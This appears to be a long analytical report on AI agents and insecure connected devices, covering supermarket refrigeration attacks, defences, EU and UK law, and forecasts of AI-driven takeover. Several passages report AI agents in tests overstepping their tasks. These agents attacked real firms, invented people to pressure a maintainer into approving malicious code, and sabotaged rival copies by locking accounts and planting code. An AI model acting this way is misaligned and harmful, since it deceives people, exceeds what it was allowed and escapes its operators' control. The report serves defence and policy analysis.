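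Opus 4.7 attacked a real company as a means to its task, but most of the 15 systems that ran the Mythos 5 package were of no use to that model's task. Mythos 5 had aimed the package at a fictional company. One of the systems belonged to a security firm that the model had not targeted, although it then used the firm's credentials to get further in. Owners of connected devices could be harmed in much the same way. If an agent tampered with software that a thermostat maker also used, homes might lose their heating even though the agent's plans didn't involve them.

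The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests in late July. It ran a challenge for agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and material that earlier agents had left behind.

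In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but he refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that several cases came close and that preventing harm in them depended on a person being vigilant.

These agents, too, were trying to solve the challenge. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, but they deceived the maintainer because his approval would have helped. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. These runs resemble the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, and the calculation about hopeless tasks would lead us to expect overstepping in them. But the mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents overstepped even when they had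 what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it can't yet say when they understood that they were dealing with real people. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents did not break out of AISI's isolated test system, so "rogue" slightly overstates what happened.

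Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that some commentators wondered whether the earlier disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic were a stunt to show off powerful products. AISI's findings make this hard to believe, since AISI is a government body with no model to sell. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

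### Agents that got in each other's way

All of those agents had instructions to break into something. Anthropic tested more ordinary work in an experiment it published in August 2026. It gave three copies of the same model four hours to rewrite one program, but it assigned each a different programming language and didn't tell them about one another.

The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and planted malicious code disguised as a rival's work. Again the sabotage was a means to another goal, since each copy was trying to get its own version of the program to run and the others kept replacing it.

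Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had already locked the others out. In many of the truces, the copies apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. The experiment ran entirely on virtual machines, though Anthropic says it was inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use.

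Two agents from different companies could have conflicting jobs in the same house, one keeping the bedrooms warm and the other keeping the energy bill down. If they mistook each other's commands for sabotage, they might start locking each other out of the thermostat. They might also lock out the owner, because when she turns the dial by hand, an agent may detect only that the setting has changed again. Nobody has published a test of this, so it is a guess.

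Anthropic's other experiments suggest that agents can act together without planning to. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In one trial, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work the same name. In another, agents competing for a limited system sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. Agents that set prices in a simulated market matched one another to the penny even after Anthropic removed their direct communication channels.

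This bears on the condition of coordination, because agents could act together without messages or a central server. Suppose a million home agents run on the same model and learn at the same moment that electricity has become cheap. If they all switch on 2-kilowatt heaters within a few seconds, demand rises by 2,000 megawatts, two thirds of the fast reserve for continental Europe's grid, even though no agent has done anything unreasonable. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly because their circumstances will differ. Temperatures would also differ across a million homes, but a shared price signal would still push the agents toward acting at the same time.

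Testing each agent separately would miss problems that arise only when agents work together. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that simulated consultancies and software teams of several agents found solutions that were more effective but less ethical than a single agent's. A thermostat agent that passes every test on its own may therefore behave worse as part of a team that runs a building.

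### People using AI, and AI that goes too far

Varun Chandrasekaran considers people using AI the bigger danger for now. ETV Bharat quotes him as saying that "a malicious human being is now supercharged with AI" and reports him saying that this was happening at scale. Two cases support his view. A person decided to rob the Monterrey water utility and used Claude to do it. In GTG-1002, a case described by the Cooperative AI Foundation, harmful work was deliberately split among several agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch it.

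People also have reasons to harm device owners. A criminal may want a ransom, a former partner may want revenge, and a government may want to frighten another country's shoppers. An outsider who hijacks a home assistant has a motive like these. An AI system that is only trying to get more computing power gains nothing by shutting off someone's heating.

AISI replies that capable agents with privileged access can cause harm without deliberate misuse, by going beyond what their operators authorised. This doesn't contradict Chandrasekaran, who was ranking today's threats, but it does mean that looking only for hostile intent, in a person or a model, would miss some of the danger. The maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive was still a target, even though the agent was only trying to solve a puzzle.

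The agents in these cases targeted companies, software developers and one another, and none turned household devices against their owners. In the three incidents, the agents had also been told to hack something, and some of the usual safeguards were switched off. No sensible company would set up a home assistant that way. The share of runs that went wrong ranged from six in 141,006 at Anthropic to ten in 122 at AISI, depending largely on how the tests were set up. Neither figure can be used to estimate how often an agent managing heating would overstep.

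The conditions that encouraged overreach generalize to homes more readily than the rates do. METR says impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and AISI lists task difficulty as one of several factors behind its own incident. People often set impossible tasks by accident. A landlord might tell an agent to keep every flat at 21°C through January on a budget that only covers 17°C. The agent could report that this can't be done. It could also find ways to cheat, such as cutting the heat in flats whose tenants are out all day, changing the temperature readings, or using a badly protected boiler in the building next door.

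## What would stop it?

An attack on device owners needs all five conditions, so removing any one of them stops the attack or makes it less severe. Most of the measures that do this are old and cost little when manufacturers build them in from the start. Adding them to equipment that is already installed costs far more, and the law mostly doesn't cover that equipment.

### Keeping strangers away from the controls

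Many controllers have a control page that opens in an ordinary web browser. If the page is on the public internet, anyone can try to guess the password or look for a flaw. Taking the page off the public internet prevents strangers from doing either, even if the password is weak and the software is ten years old. A contractor who still needs the page can reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that requires a login. The VPN then becomes the target, which is why five US agencies told operators on 5 November to keep VPN gateways on the latest version, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems* (2026).

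The shops went online to meet European rules as well as to allow remote maintenance. The rules require them to keep timestamped temperature records and have an alarm, as Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* explains. Records and alarms only need outgoing data, so a shop could send its readings over a link that accepts no commands, take its control page offline and pay for more visits from the contractor.

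Unique passwords stop an intruder from using one factory password on every unit of a model. But contractors may look after hundreds of sites and don't want hundreds of passwords. Copeland gave one of its controllers a maintenance account whose password changed daily in a predictable way, so anyone who knew the pattern could work it out. "The customers asked us to give them repeatable passwords," a Copeland vice president said, according to Jacobs in *Copeland refrigeration controllers hit by critical flaws threatening supermarkets and cold storage*. The company has since removed the predictable passwords.

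Separate networks limit what an intruder can reach from the first machine he takes over. Amir Preminger of Claroty advises operators to divide their networks and put controllers behind a VPN or a private gateway on a mobile network. The attack on the smaller Polish heat plant showed that a private mobile network must be divided too, with each controller accepting connections only from the few machines that need to reach it. At home, an owner can put her TV box on the router's guest network, though her phone may then have trouble finding it.

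None of this would have helped the owners of DJI's vacuum cleaners, because the check was missing from DJI's server. Checking which account owns a device takes almost no work, but keeping the ownership records accurate takes more, since people sell their vacuum cleaners, move out of rented flats and divorce. The check also fails if the intruder controls the server. To prevent that, a maker could have each device accept only commands signed with a secret key on the owner's phone, so that the server could pass commands on but not create them. An owner who lost her phone would then have to set up the device again.

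### CERT-FR's advice to the shops

CERT-FR published its alert on 12 October, within hours of the attack on French refrigeration, and updated it over the following days. According to Alliancy's opinion column *Cyber Resilience Act*, the alert told operators to end all direct exposure to the internet, check every setting, including the defrost periods, and restore remote access only through a secure VPN or a protected network.

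The advice differed for equipment that intruders had already reached. Gândul's *Incident de securitate ce vizează vulnerabilități ale unor instalații frigorifice* reports that the Romanian cyber agency advised operators to disconnect the compromised controller from the internet, reset it to factory settings and reconfigure it. They should then update the software, set new passwords and set up a VPN.

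A factory reset erases whatever the intruder left behind, such as an extra account or an eight-hour defrost, but it doesn't fix the software flaw. It may also restore the original factory password, so another intruder can get in the same way. Tom's Guide's *Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés* quotes, in French, CERT-FR's warning that such a device "will remain vulnerable and will certainly be compromised again". The order of the steps matters because an operator who resets a controller while it is still online may lose control of it again before he has finished re-entering the defrost schedule. If the maker no longer issues updates, the operator can't fix the flaw and has to keep the controller behind a protected connection until it is replaced.

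The response also carried risks. CERT-FR suggested that shops check their insurance contracts before cutting off the data going to their refrigeration contractor, according to Alliancy. Italy's cyber agency wanted security staff, shop operators and maintenance firms to coordinate their checks so that the response didn't interrupt the cooling, Exame reports. Vincent Strubel, the head of CERT-FR's parent agency, said that operators who couldn't disconnect should at least filter connections very strictly. Ireland's cyber agency accepted, as a temporary measure, a filter that admits only known contractors' addresses, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*. An intruder who takes over a contractor's computer would still get through the filter.

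Many French operators did disconnect. The number of exposed Danfoss control panels that Censys could see in France fell by 71 percent in three days, to 537, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *France*. Panels with old and new software disappeared at about the same rate, whereas updates would have raised the share of up-to-date panels among those still visible. Censys thought disconnection was probably the best choice, and it was quicker than updating. Jason Pearce of Claroty says that companies have to test an update and schedule a time to install it, which can take weeks for equipment that never stops running (Information Age's *French fridge hacks could 'absolutely' happen in Australia*).

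The number of exposed panels fell much less outside France, and most of the shops that lost food in November were in other countries. This is only suggestive, because the attackers may have had other reasons for targeting those countries. But it fits the simplest explanation of why the advice worked, which is that it removed access without anyone having to know how the attackers had got in.

### Fewer permissions for the assistant

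An AI assistant has access to devices because the owner gave it, so the remedy is to give it less access. A narrow list of allowed actions might let it set a bedroom thermostat between 17 and 23°C and do nothing else to the heating. A program outside the model has to enforce the list, or text planted in a calendar invitation could make the model ignore the list.

For locks, heat and gas, the program can also stop and ask a person to approve a command before running it. The request has to reach them by a route the model can't use, such as a button in a phone app, and it has to state the actual command, such as "Turn off all heating until Monday?" A general question like "Allow the assistant to continue?" isn't useful, because a hijacked assistant may have told them it is doing something harmless.

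Someone asked to confirm twenty actions a day will soon approve them without reading. A platform can ask less often by requiring approval only for the more dangerous of two opposite actions, so an assistant can lock a door or turn off a gas hob freely but needs approval to unlock the door or light the hob. Heating is dangerous if turned too far up or down, so a permitted temperature range is more practical than asking each time. People should also be able to bypass the approval process in an emergency, so that nobody has to find their phone to get out of a burning house.

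Narrow permissions also help when no outsider is involved. The landlord's agent with the impossible heating budget can't falsify temperature readings if it has no permission to write them. The landlord could also tell it that "this can't be done" is an acceptable answer. That would reduce the pressure to overstep, and it is about the only thing an ordinary owner can do about an agent's purpose. The permission limits are still needed, because some agents in AISI's tests overstepped even when they could have solved their task properly.

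### Making a million devices harder to command than one

A maker's server could limit how many devices one account can control. Most customers own only a handful of a maker's devices, so a limit of fifty would inconvenience some landlords and hotels, but they could apply for an exception. It would also have stopped Azdoufal's program at fifty vacuum cleaners, even with DJI's ownership check missing. Fifty is arbitrary, but almost any limit would have cut the number he could control by more than 90%.

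Updates need a different limit, because a maker has good reasons to send them to everyone. It can send a new version to 1 percent of its thermostats and wait to see whether customers complain before sending it to the rest. In a fleet of a million, a bad update caught at that stage would leave 10,000 homes cold instead of all of them. The wait has to be long enough for faults to appear. The fault in Nest's December 2015 update lay dormant for about two weeks, so a one-week trial would have missed it, and an attacker could build in a longer delay. Makers also have to weigh the protection against the delay to security fixes.

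Random delays can also keep devices from acting in unison. If each of the 1.5 million heaters that could use up continental Europe's fast reserve waited a random time of up to ten minutes before acting on a remote command, demand would rise by only about 5 megawatts a second. The UK's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 already require home car chargers to have a random delay, normally of up to ten minutes, which the owner can override. An intruder who can rewrite the charger's software can remove the delay, so it is a better defence against a hijacked account or a shared price signal than against a worm.

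Internet providers can slow or stop a worm by disconnecting infected devices. If each copy of a worm makes 1.1 new copies on average, and providers disconnect one infected device in five before it spreads the worm, the average falls to 0.88 and the worm dies out.

An internet provider can usually see that suspicious traffic is coming from a home, but not whether the television box or the doorbell sent it. It can warn the customer, who may not understand the message, or cut off the whole house, which might also stop her from controlling the heating. The provider pays for the support calls, while the benefit goes to strangers, many of them abroad. Many of the devices in the Kimwolf botnet were outside Europe, so even excellent work by European providers would have left most of it running.

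### Limits a command can't change

Inexpensive limits on each cabinet's regulator would probably have saved most of the food in the October attack. Innovation Post's *L'attacco ai frigoriferi dei supermercati e i requisiti dell'iper ammortamento* describes a supermarket's cold equipment as having several levels. Each cabinet has a small regulator that reads a temperature probe and works the valves, fans and defrost. The attackers reached the shop's main controller, which sits above the regulators. The US agencies recommend setting safe limits on the devices below the controller, with an alert whenever a device goes outside them.

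A time limit on defrosts works better than a temperature limit alone, because a defrost is supposed to produce heat, but one hour is too short to thaw the stock. The regulator also needs a minimum gap between defrosts, since the intruder could order four in a row. With both rules in place, a command for an eight-hour defrost would have very little effect.

The main controller must not be able to change the limit, or the intruder will change it first. Someone then has to visit the cabinet whenever the shop has a good reason for a different schedule. Those visits would be a significant expense across 700 shops, but avoiding €20 million in spoiled food would pay for many of them.

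In homes, besides a separate frost thermostat, owners need manual controls that work offline and override remote commands. A thermostat could keep a manual setting for four hours regardless of remote commands. Electricity companies would dislike this, since it would have made Xcel's scheme less effective on the afternoon when the company needed it most. An owner who wanted the discount could knowingly agree to give up the protection.

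Businesses can shorten an attack if they are able to rebuild their systems. The US agencies advise operators to keep tested backups offline and off-site, according to Food Processing's *Feds Warn U.S. Grocers About Refrigeration Cyberattacks in Europe*. The Polish heat plant recovered quickly because it had copies of its controllers' programs. A shop also needs a record of its settings from before the intrusion, or a factory reset will leave it with a clean controller but without the settings for equipment such as its fish counter.

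### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest law on the security of connected products. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available for a flaw, or within a month for an incident, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

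The main duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027. Makers will have to assess risks, design products securely and supply security updates throughout a support period. The duties cover products they put on the market from that date and older ones that undergo a "substantial modification" (Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*). According to Alliancy, the support period must reflect how long people can expect to use the product and last at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act*).

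The law covers most hardware and software that connects to a network, from baby monitors to industrial controllers. It also covers the maker's remote data processing, so a server like DJI's seems to fall within it. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists exemptions for products that have their own EU rules, such as medical devices and motor vehicles.

It is less clear whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers AI assistants. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* reports that, under the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, software that runs remotely and that users merely access is not a covered product "on that basis alone". A thermostat maker's own assistant would probably count as part of the thermostat, but an independent AI agent that runs on another company's servers, and that the owner links to her thermostat herself, might not be covered. This is an inference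 from one sentence of the guidance, and a regulator could read it differently.

Britain's rules are narrower but came earlier. The security regime under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 took effect on 29 April 2024 and bans universal default passwords on connected products sold to consumers. Makers must also publish a contact for people who find flaws and say how long they will supply security updates. The law sets no minimum period, so a maker can comply by announcing a short one. It also excludes purpose-built commercial equipment, such as a supermarket's refrigeration controller.

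The United States chose a voluntary label for wireless consumer products, the Cyber Trust Mark, which the Federal Communications Commission approved in March 2024. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the program, withdrew in December 2025, before shoppers could look for the label. Even a successful label would influence only people who are buying a new device and care about its security.

### Devices that nobody supports

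All three schemes mainly cover products that people have yet to buy. The controllers in the French shops were already installed, and Danfoss had stopped supporting some of them years earlier.

*EU cyber law won't force fixes for fridge controllers* (Martin, 2026) reports that after the attack, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, confirmed that makers must report attacks on products they no longer support but don't have to fix those products. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) seems to describe a broader duty, with makers responsible for handling flaws throughout a product's "full operational lifecycle". ENISA's answer is the better guide because it addressed this case.

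The law may even have given one maker a reason to stop supporting old devices. Martin reports that in October 2025 Danfoss announced a "hard End of Service" for old controllers, citing recent European legislation and saying that continued support would bring new legal duties to maintain security updates. ENISA reads the law as imposing no such duty for units sold before December 2027, so Danfoss may have been overcautious. Still, a company's lawyers will usually prefer ending support to arguing about what counts as support.

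Other laws don't close this gap. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will let courts treat a product as defective if its maker fails to provide security updates within its control, but only for new products from December 2026. NIS2, the EU directive on the security of important organisations, covers food wholesalers and industrial producers but not retail as such, according to Alliancy. So if a French grocer has a ten-year-old controller, the supplier may have no duty to repair it, and the grocer may have no duty under NIS2 to protect it. The grocer would then have to rely on his contract with whoever services the fridges.

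Danfoss recommends replacing old controllers. This is sound advice, but intruders also got into its newer AK-SM 800A where nobody had installed the updates. A new controller protects a shop for only a few years if nobody updates it.

None of the product laws provides money to protect existing machines, but governments could help pay. Italy has long given tax relief for machinery connected to networks, though Innovation Post points out that no rule required a check that the suppliers' remote access was secure. The tax relief for 2026 to 2028 also covers industrial firewalls, network separation and secure access gateways.

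A maker could also design devices to retire safely. On the day support ended, a refrigerator controller, even a forgotten one, would stop accepting remote commands and keep the refrigerator cold under local control. Some owners would be furious at losing a service they had paid for, so the maker would have to announce the date before the sale. Warning owners individually is less reliable because, as Alliancy's columnist argues, makers often know what they delivered better than what is still running.

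### AI on the defenders' side

Anthropic announced a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program on 8 October 2026, four days before it published its research on self-replicating models. It promised to bring its strongest Claude models, on-site engineers and latest research to the companies that supply power and water operators with security, manufacturing and technology, according to ETV Bharat. Working with suppliers makes sense because a repair by one of them can fix a flaw for thousands of customers, provided they install it. In CBS News' *Federal agencies warn organizations about potential cyberattacks on industrial refrigerators*, Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology warned that only a limited number of companies make industrial refrigeration, which also means that repairs at those few companies could reach many customers. There are no published results yet to judge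 the programme by.

In *ALIoTh*, Pironti, Arena and colleagues (2026) propose a team of AI agents that would test a building's connected devices by trying to break into them. The agents would start from the client's list of every device, with its model and software version. Many shops would struggle to produce that list, and drawing it up might protect them as much as the test would. A criminal could also use a similar system.

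A defending AI system needs limits too, since it may have the power to cut devices off. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with such limits, built for the gateway between a group of devices and the wider network. Language models read a summary of the traffic and propose protections from a fixed catalogue of ten, such as separating devices or blocking an address. An ordinary program then rejects any combination whose protections conflict or would use too much computing power, and only this program can act. An attacker's traffic might mislead the models, but it can't make the system do anything outside the catalogue.

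In tests with 500 and 1,000 decisions on replayed attack traffic, the system never activated conflicting protections. The program's rules forbid such conflicts, so this shows that the design works as intended. It doesn't show that the protections stopped the attacks, because the system starts after something else has detected them. Its structure is still a good model for a home assistant, because the language model only makes suggestions and a simple program decides from a short list.

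Whether AI helps attackers or defenders first depends mostly on how fixes reach devices. Defenders have advantages, because they can study their own source code, test products before anyone buys them and use the strongest models before those become freely available. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones in cyber skills by the four to seven months AISI found, a closed programme like Anthropic's could give defenders roughly that much of a head start.

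Half a year would be ample for DJI, which closed its flaw for everyone within days, but far too short for supermarket refrigeration. In March and August 2025, Danfoss released fixes for flaws that Claroty had found, and Claroty held back its full findings until August 2026 to give customers time to install them. Even so, most of the AK-SM 800A services that Forescout could see after the attacks were still running outdated software. An AI system that found such flaws in an afternoon would have helped attackers, who don't have to wait for scheduled maintenance, but not those shops, because their delay was in installing the fixes.

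Defenders will probably benefit from AI first where makers can update every device remotely, and attackers where someone has to update each device in person. The oldest devices are in the worst position because AI can help either side find their flaws, but no maker is left to fix them. Owners can still protect these devices by disconnecting them.

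## Is such a scenario near?

In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company warned that AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Several network security professionals called this far-fetched or nearly impossible. Both sides mostly agree that AI models are getting better at breaking into machines, but they disagree about how much harder it would be to control every machine than to break into many. Neither side was thinking mainly of devices such as heaters and freezers.

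### Amodei's six to twelve months

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He thinks that a swarm with greater capabilities and a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within a year, and perhaps within six months, such a swarm might succeed in "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

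His window runs from March to September 2027. He warns about what a swarm could do if it were as misaligned as the July agents, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if September 2027 passed without an attack. A capable swarm might exist but never attempt one, or AI companies might have fixed the misalignment in time. This is reasonable in a warning, but it makes the claim very hard to check.

"Taking over the entire internet" could also mean several things. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said a takeover would be nearly impossible and expensive because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). She thinks it is more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

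If the scenario means capturing most connected devices, no known botnet comes close. In March 2026 the US Justice Department acted with German and Canadian police against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, according to a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews. That is about one in 7,000 of the world's 21.1 billion connected devices. Infecting all of them would take 13 doublings, or 39 days if the botnet doubled every three days and 91 days if it doubled every seven. Amodei's window leaves enough time for that growth, but a botnet runs out of weak devices long before it has infected every connected device.

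Amodei's warning is more plausible if read more loosely, but that reading has less to do with devices turned against their owners. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global impact, and that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage. The Amazon outage of October 2025 showed how much can stop working when one provider fails, though nobody gained control of the devices.

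Sabin also points out that the warning seems to extrapolate from the Hugging Face agents, which were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers switched off. Amodei replies that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Those incidents also occurred in hacking tests, so they do little to answer Sabin's objection. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that hundreds of agents can coordinate, but it is no evidence that they could keep control of millions of machines whose owners wanted them back.

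### The British forecast for 2028

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a more modest forecast on 3 November 2026. It thinks criminals are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. Ransomware locks an organisation's files or systems until it pays. Critical infrastructure includes energy, transport, food and healthcare (Eastern Eye, *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*).

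On the probability scale that British intelligence assessments use, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent and "likely" means 55 to 75 percent. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a trade association's summary, has only "likely", but "highly likely" appears in both news reports and is probably the agency's own wording.

This forecast is better than Amodei's because it gives a date and a type of event, so people will be able to tell whether it came true. It also comes from an agency that sees many attacks. The agency received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026).

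Its previous forecast has held up reasonably well too. In May 2025 the NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* predicted that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers, which had already fallen to days. The worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 could exploit newly published flaws without human help, though only in a laboratory.

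But the event the agency expects is much smaller than the scenario in question. One attack on one hospital would fulfil the forecast, even if it locked only the appointment system and did not affect the heating. People would also choose the attack's purpose. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but considers it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. The forecast therefore supports the view that people using AI are the nearer danger, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI system would act on its own.

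The British government is also preparing for that possibility. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it has committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI bots. The spending shows that ministers take the risk seriously, but they may not know when to expect it.

### Better intruders and old machines

The least speculative argument for expecting such a scenario soon is that AI models are getting better at breaking into computer systems while the equipment they might attack is hardly changing.

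Models have improved quickly. Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed the simulated "Cooling Tower" attack in April 2026 but completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in May. The companies that run the best models can block attackers' accounts, but attackers can switch to other models. Sabin reports that, according to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, some malicious users switched to open-source models after they ran into Claude's safeguards. If open-weight models continue to trail the best models by the four to seven months that AISI measured, blocking an account delays an attacker by about half a year.

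A lasting takeover requires more than skill at breaking in. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at exploiting flaws but hardly better at evading detection. That lack of progress matters in a staffed power station but much less in a home, where nobody is monitoring the devices.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, complained of "end-of-life systems kept running for just one more year". ITPro reports that sectors such as energy still depend on systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell told ITPro that older operational systems can be hard to patch or unable to support modern security controls.

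New laws will come too late to change this within Amodei's window, which ends about three months before the main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin in December 2027. They won't help much by the end of 2028 either. If owners replace a tenth of their equipment each year, nine in ten of the machines running when those duties begin will still be running then.

The weakness in this argument is that insecure devices are not new. Many have been online for ten years or more without a catastrophe, so their age alone can't explain why one would happen now. Something else has to change, most likely the effort an attack takes. Horne argues that AI hasn't invented new ways to attack but lets attackers find and exploit old weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable". According to techUK, most successful attacks still rely on known flaws, weak passwords and tricking people. All of these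 take attackers less effort when a program can do the work.

Sceptics can accept all this. Sabin concludes that AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more capable, but that the tactics are ones defenders already know. This is less reassuring than it could be, because defenders have not yet dealt with those tactics.

### Too many kinds of device, and too few that can do harm

An attacker who wants to take over different kinds of device has to find a way into each kind. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that using AI also makes such an attack expensive. An ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices, but an AI swarm needs models and computing power. A company that supplies a model can watch for misuse and cut off access. An attacker who uses an open model avoids that but has to pay for the computing. Either way, Lee said,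 defenders have a clear means of restraint that they have never had with botnets.

How much cost limits an attacker depends on how they use the model. AISI put the cost of a long hacking run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. If an attacker paid that for every device, capturing 2 million devices would cost $170 million, which few criminals could afford. But a model only needs to study each product once, since an ordinary program can then repeat the break-in on other units. Studying 10,000 different products at $85 each would cost $850,000, or about $2.6 million if only one run in three succeeded. These are rough figures, since AISI's runs attacked simulated networks rather than devices such as door locks. Still, they suggest that Lee's objection applies to a swarm that needs AI reasoning on every device, and much less to an attacker who uses AI for research. A worm that runs on hijacked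 processors, as Guan's did, also shifts the computing cost to its victims.

The variety of devices still protects owners, but less than it used to, and this protection will keep shrinking as the price of a run falls.

Harm depends on the number of dangerous devices rather than their share, so the fact that most connected devices could do little harm is a weaker argument against such a scenario than it looks. The 1.5 million heaters that could use up continental Europe's fast reserve of electricity would be about one in 14,000 of the world's connected devices. The attackers who spoiled food across France needed equipment at only about 700 sites.

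The big botnets so far have consisted mostly of cameras, routers and television boxes. An attacker who wanted to control heaters would have to start again with different products, many of them made by companies with proper security staff. That is a real obstacle, though a shared server like DJI's would let the attacker avoid it.

### Pulling the plug

Owners can disconnect a device, and many did after the first refrigeration attack. An AI system that revealed itself by doing damage would lose devices in the same way.

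Anthropic replies that nobody could disconnect all the copies of a self-replicating model at once. Its researchers want people to make such spread difficult but also to prepare for a world in which the replicators "are here to stay", according to CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*. This is a fair point about the network as a whole, but each owner could still unplug her own device. A worm could survive for years on forgotten television boxes even if every household that noticed a fault got rid of it in a minute.

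Disconnection comes too late if the harm is quick, as it was in France, and it may not help with a device that people can't do without. Taking a hijacked heat pump off the network works well if the pump can run without its maker's server. Otherwise, the family has to either leave the intruder in control or go without heat. How easily owners can disconnect a device therefore depends on how the manufacturer designed it, years before the attack.

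### The missing case

Nobody has recorded an AI system turning household or industrial devices against their owners on its own. Anthropic stresses that its experiments did not show a fully autonomous rogue system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

The absence of cases so far offers only limited reassurance. Language models have operated large numbers of homes for about fourteen months, since Google launched Gemini for Home in October 2025. If cases occurred at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years would be *e*^(−*rT*), which is below 5 percent only when *rT* is greater than 3. Fourteen months without a case therefore rules out a rate above about 2.6 a year, but not a rate of one a year, which would have a 31 percent chance of producing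 no cases in that time.

The same lack of reported cases is much better evidence about any particular home. If a million homes have had such an assistant throughout, the rate is probably below about three cases per million homes a year, so an owner has little reason to fear that her own assistant will harm her tonight. But an event that affected a million homes at once would count as one case, and the record so far can't rule it out.

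Both calculations assume that people would notice, but they might not. A thermostat that an agent had misused would probably just look faulty. DoNews describes an investigation, published on 11 September, that blamed OpenAI's agents for a May attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software. RubyGems had not confirmed this. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins, which dated back to April, only when it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

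The absence of past cases is also less informative when AI abilities change fast. No model had completed Cooling Tower before May 2026, so we can infer little from the years before then about what happens when many people have models that can complete it.

### Who gains from alarm

The *Los Angeles Times* article *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) mentions critics who dismissed earlier warnings as hype. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading of Amodei's essay, though he prefers to take its worries at face value. Anthropic was preparing for an IPO, its first sale of shares to the public, and a warning that AI is about to become immensely powerful could help sell those shares.

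Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful case. He believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which would like the government to require its competitors to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. He also observes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

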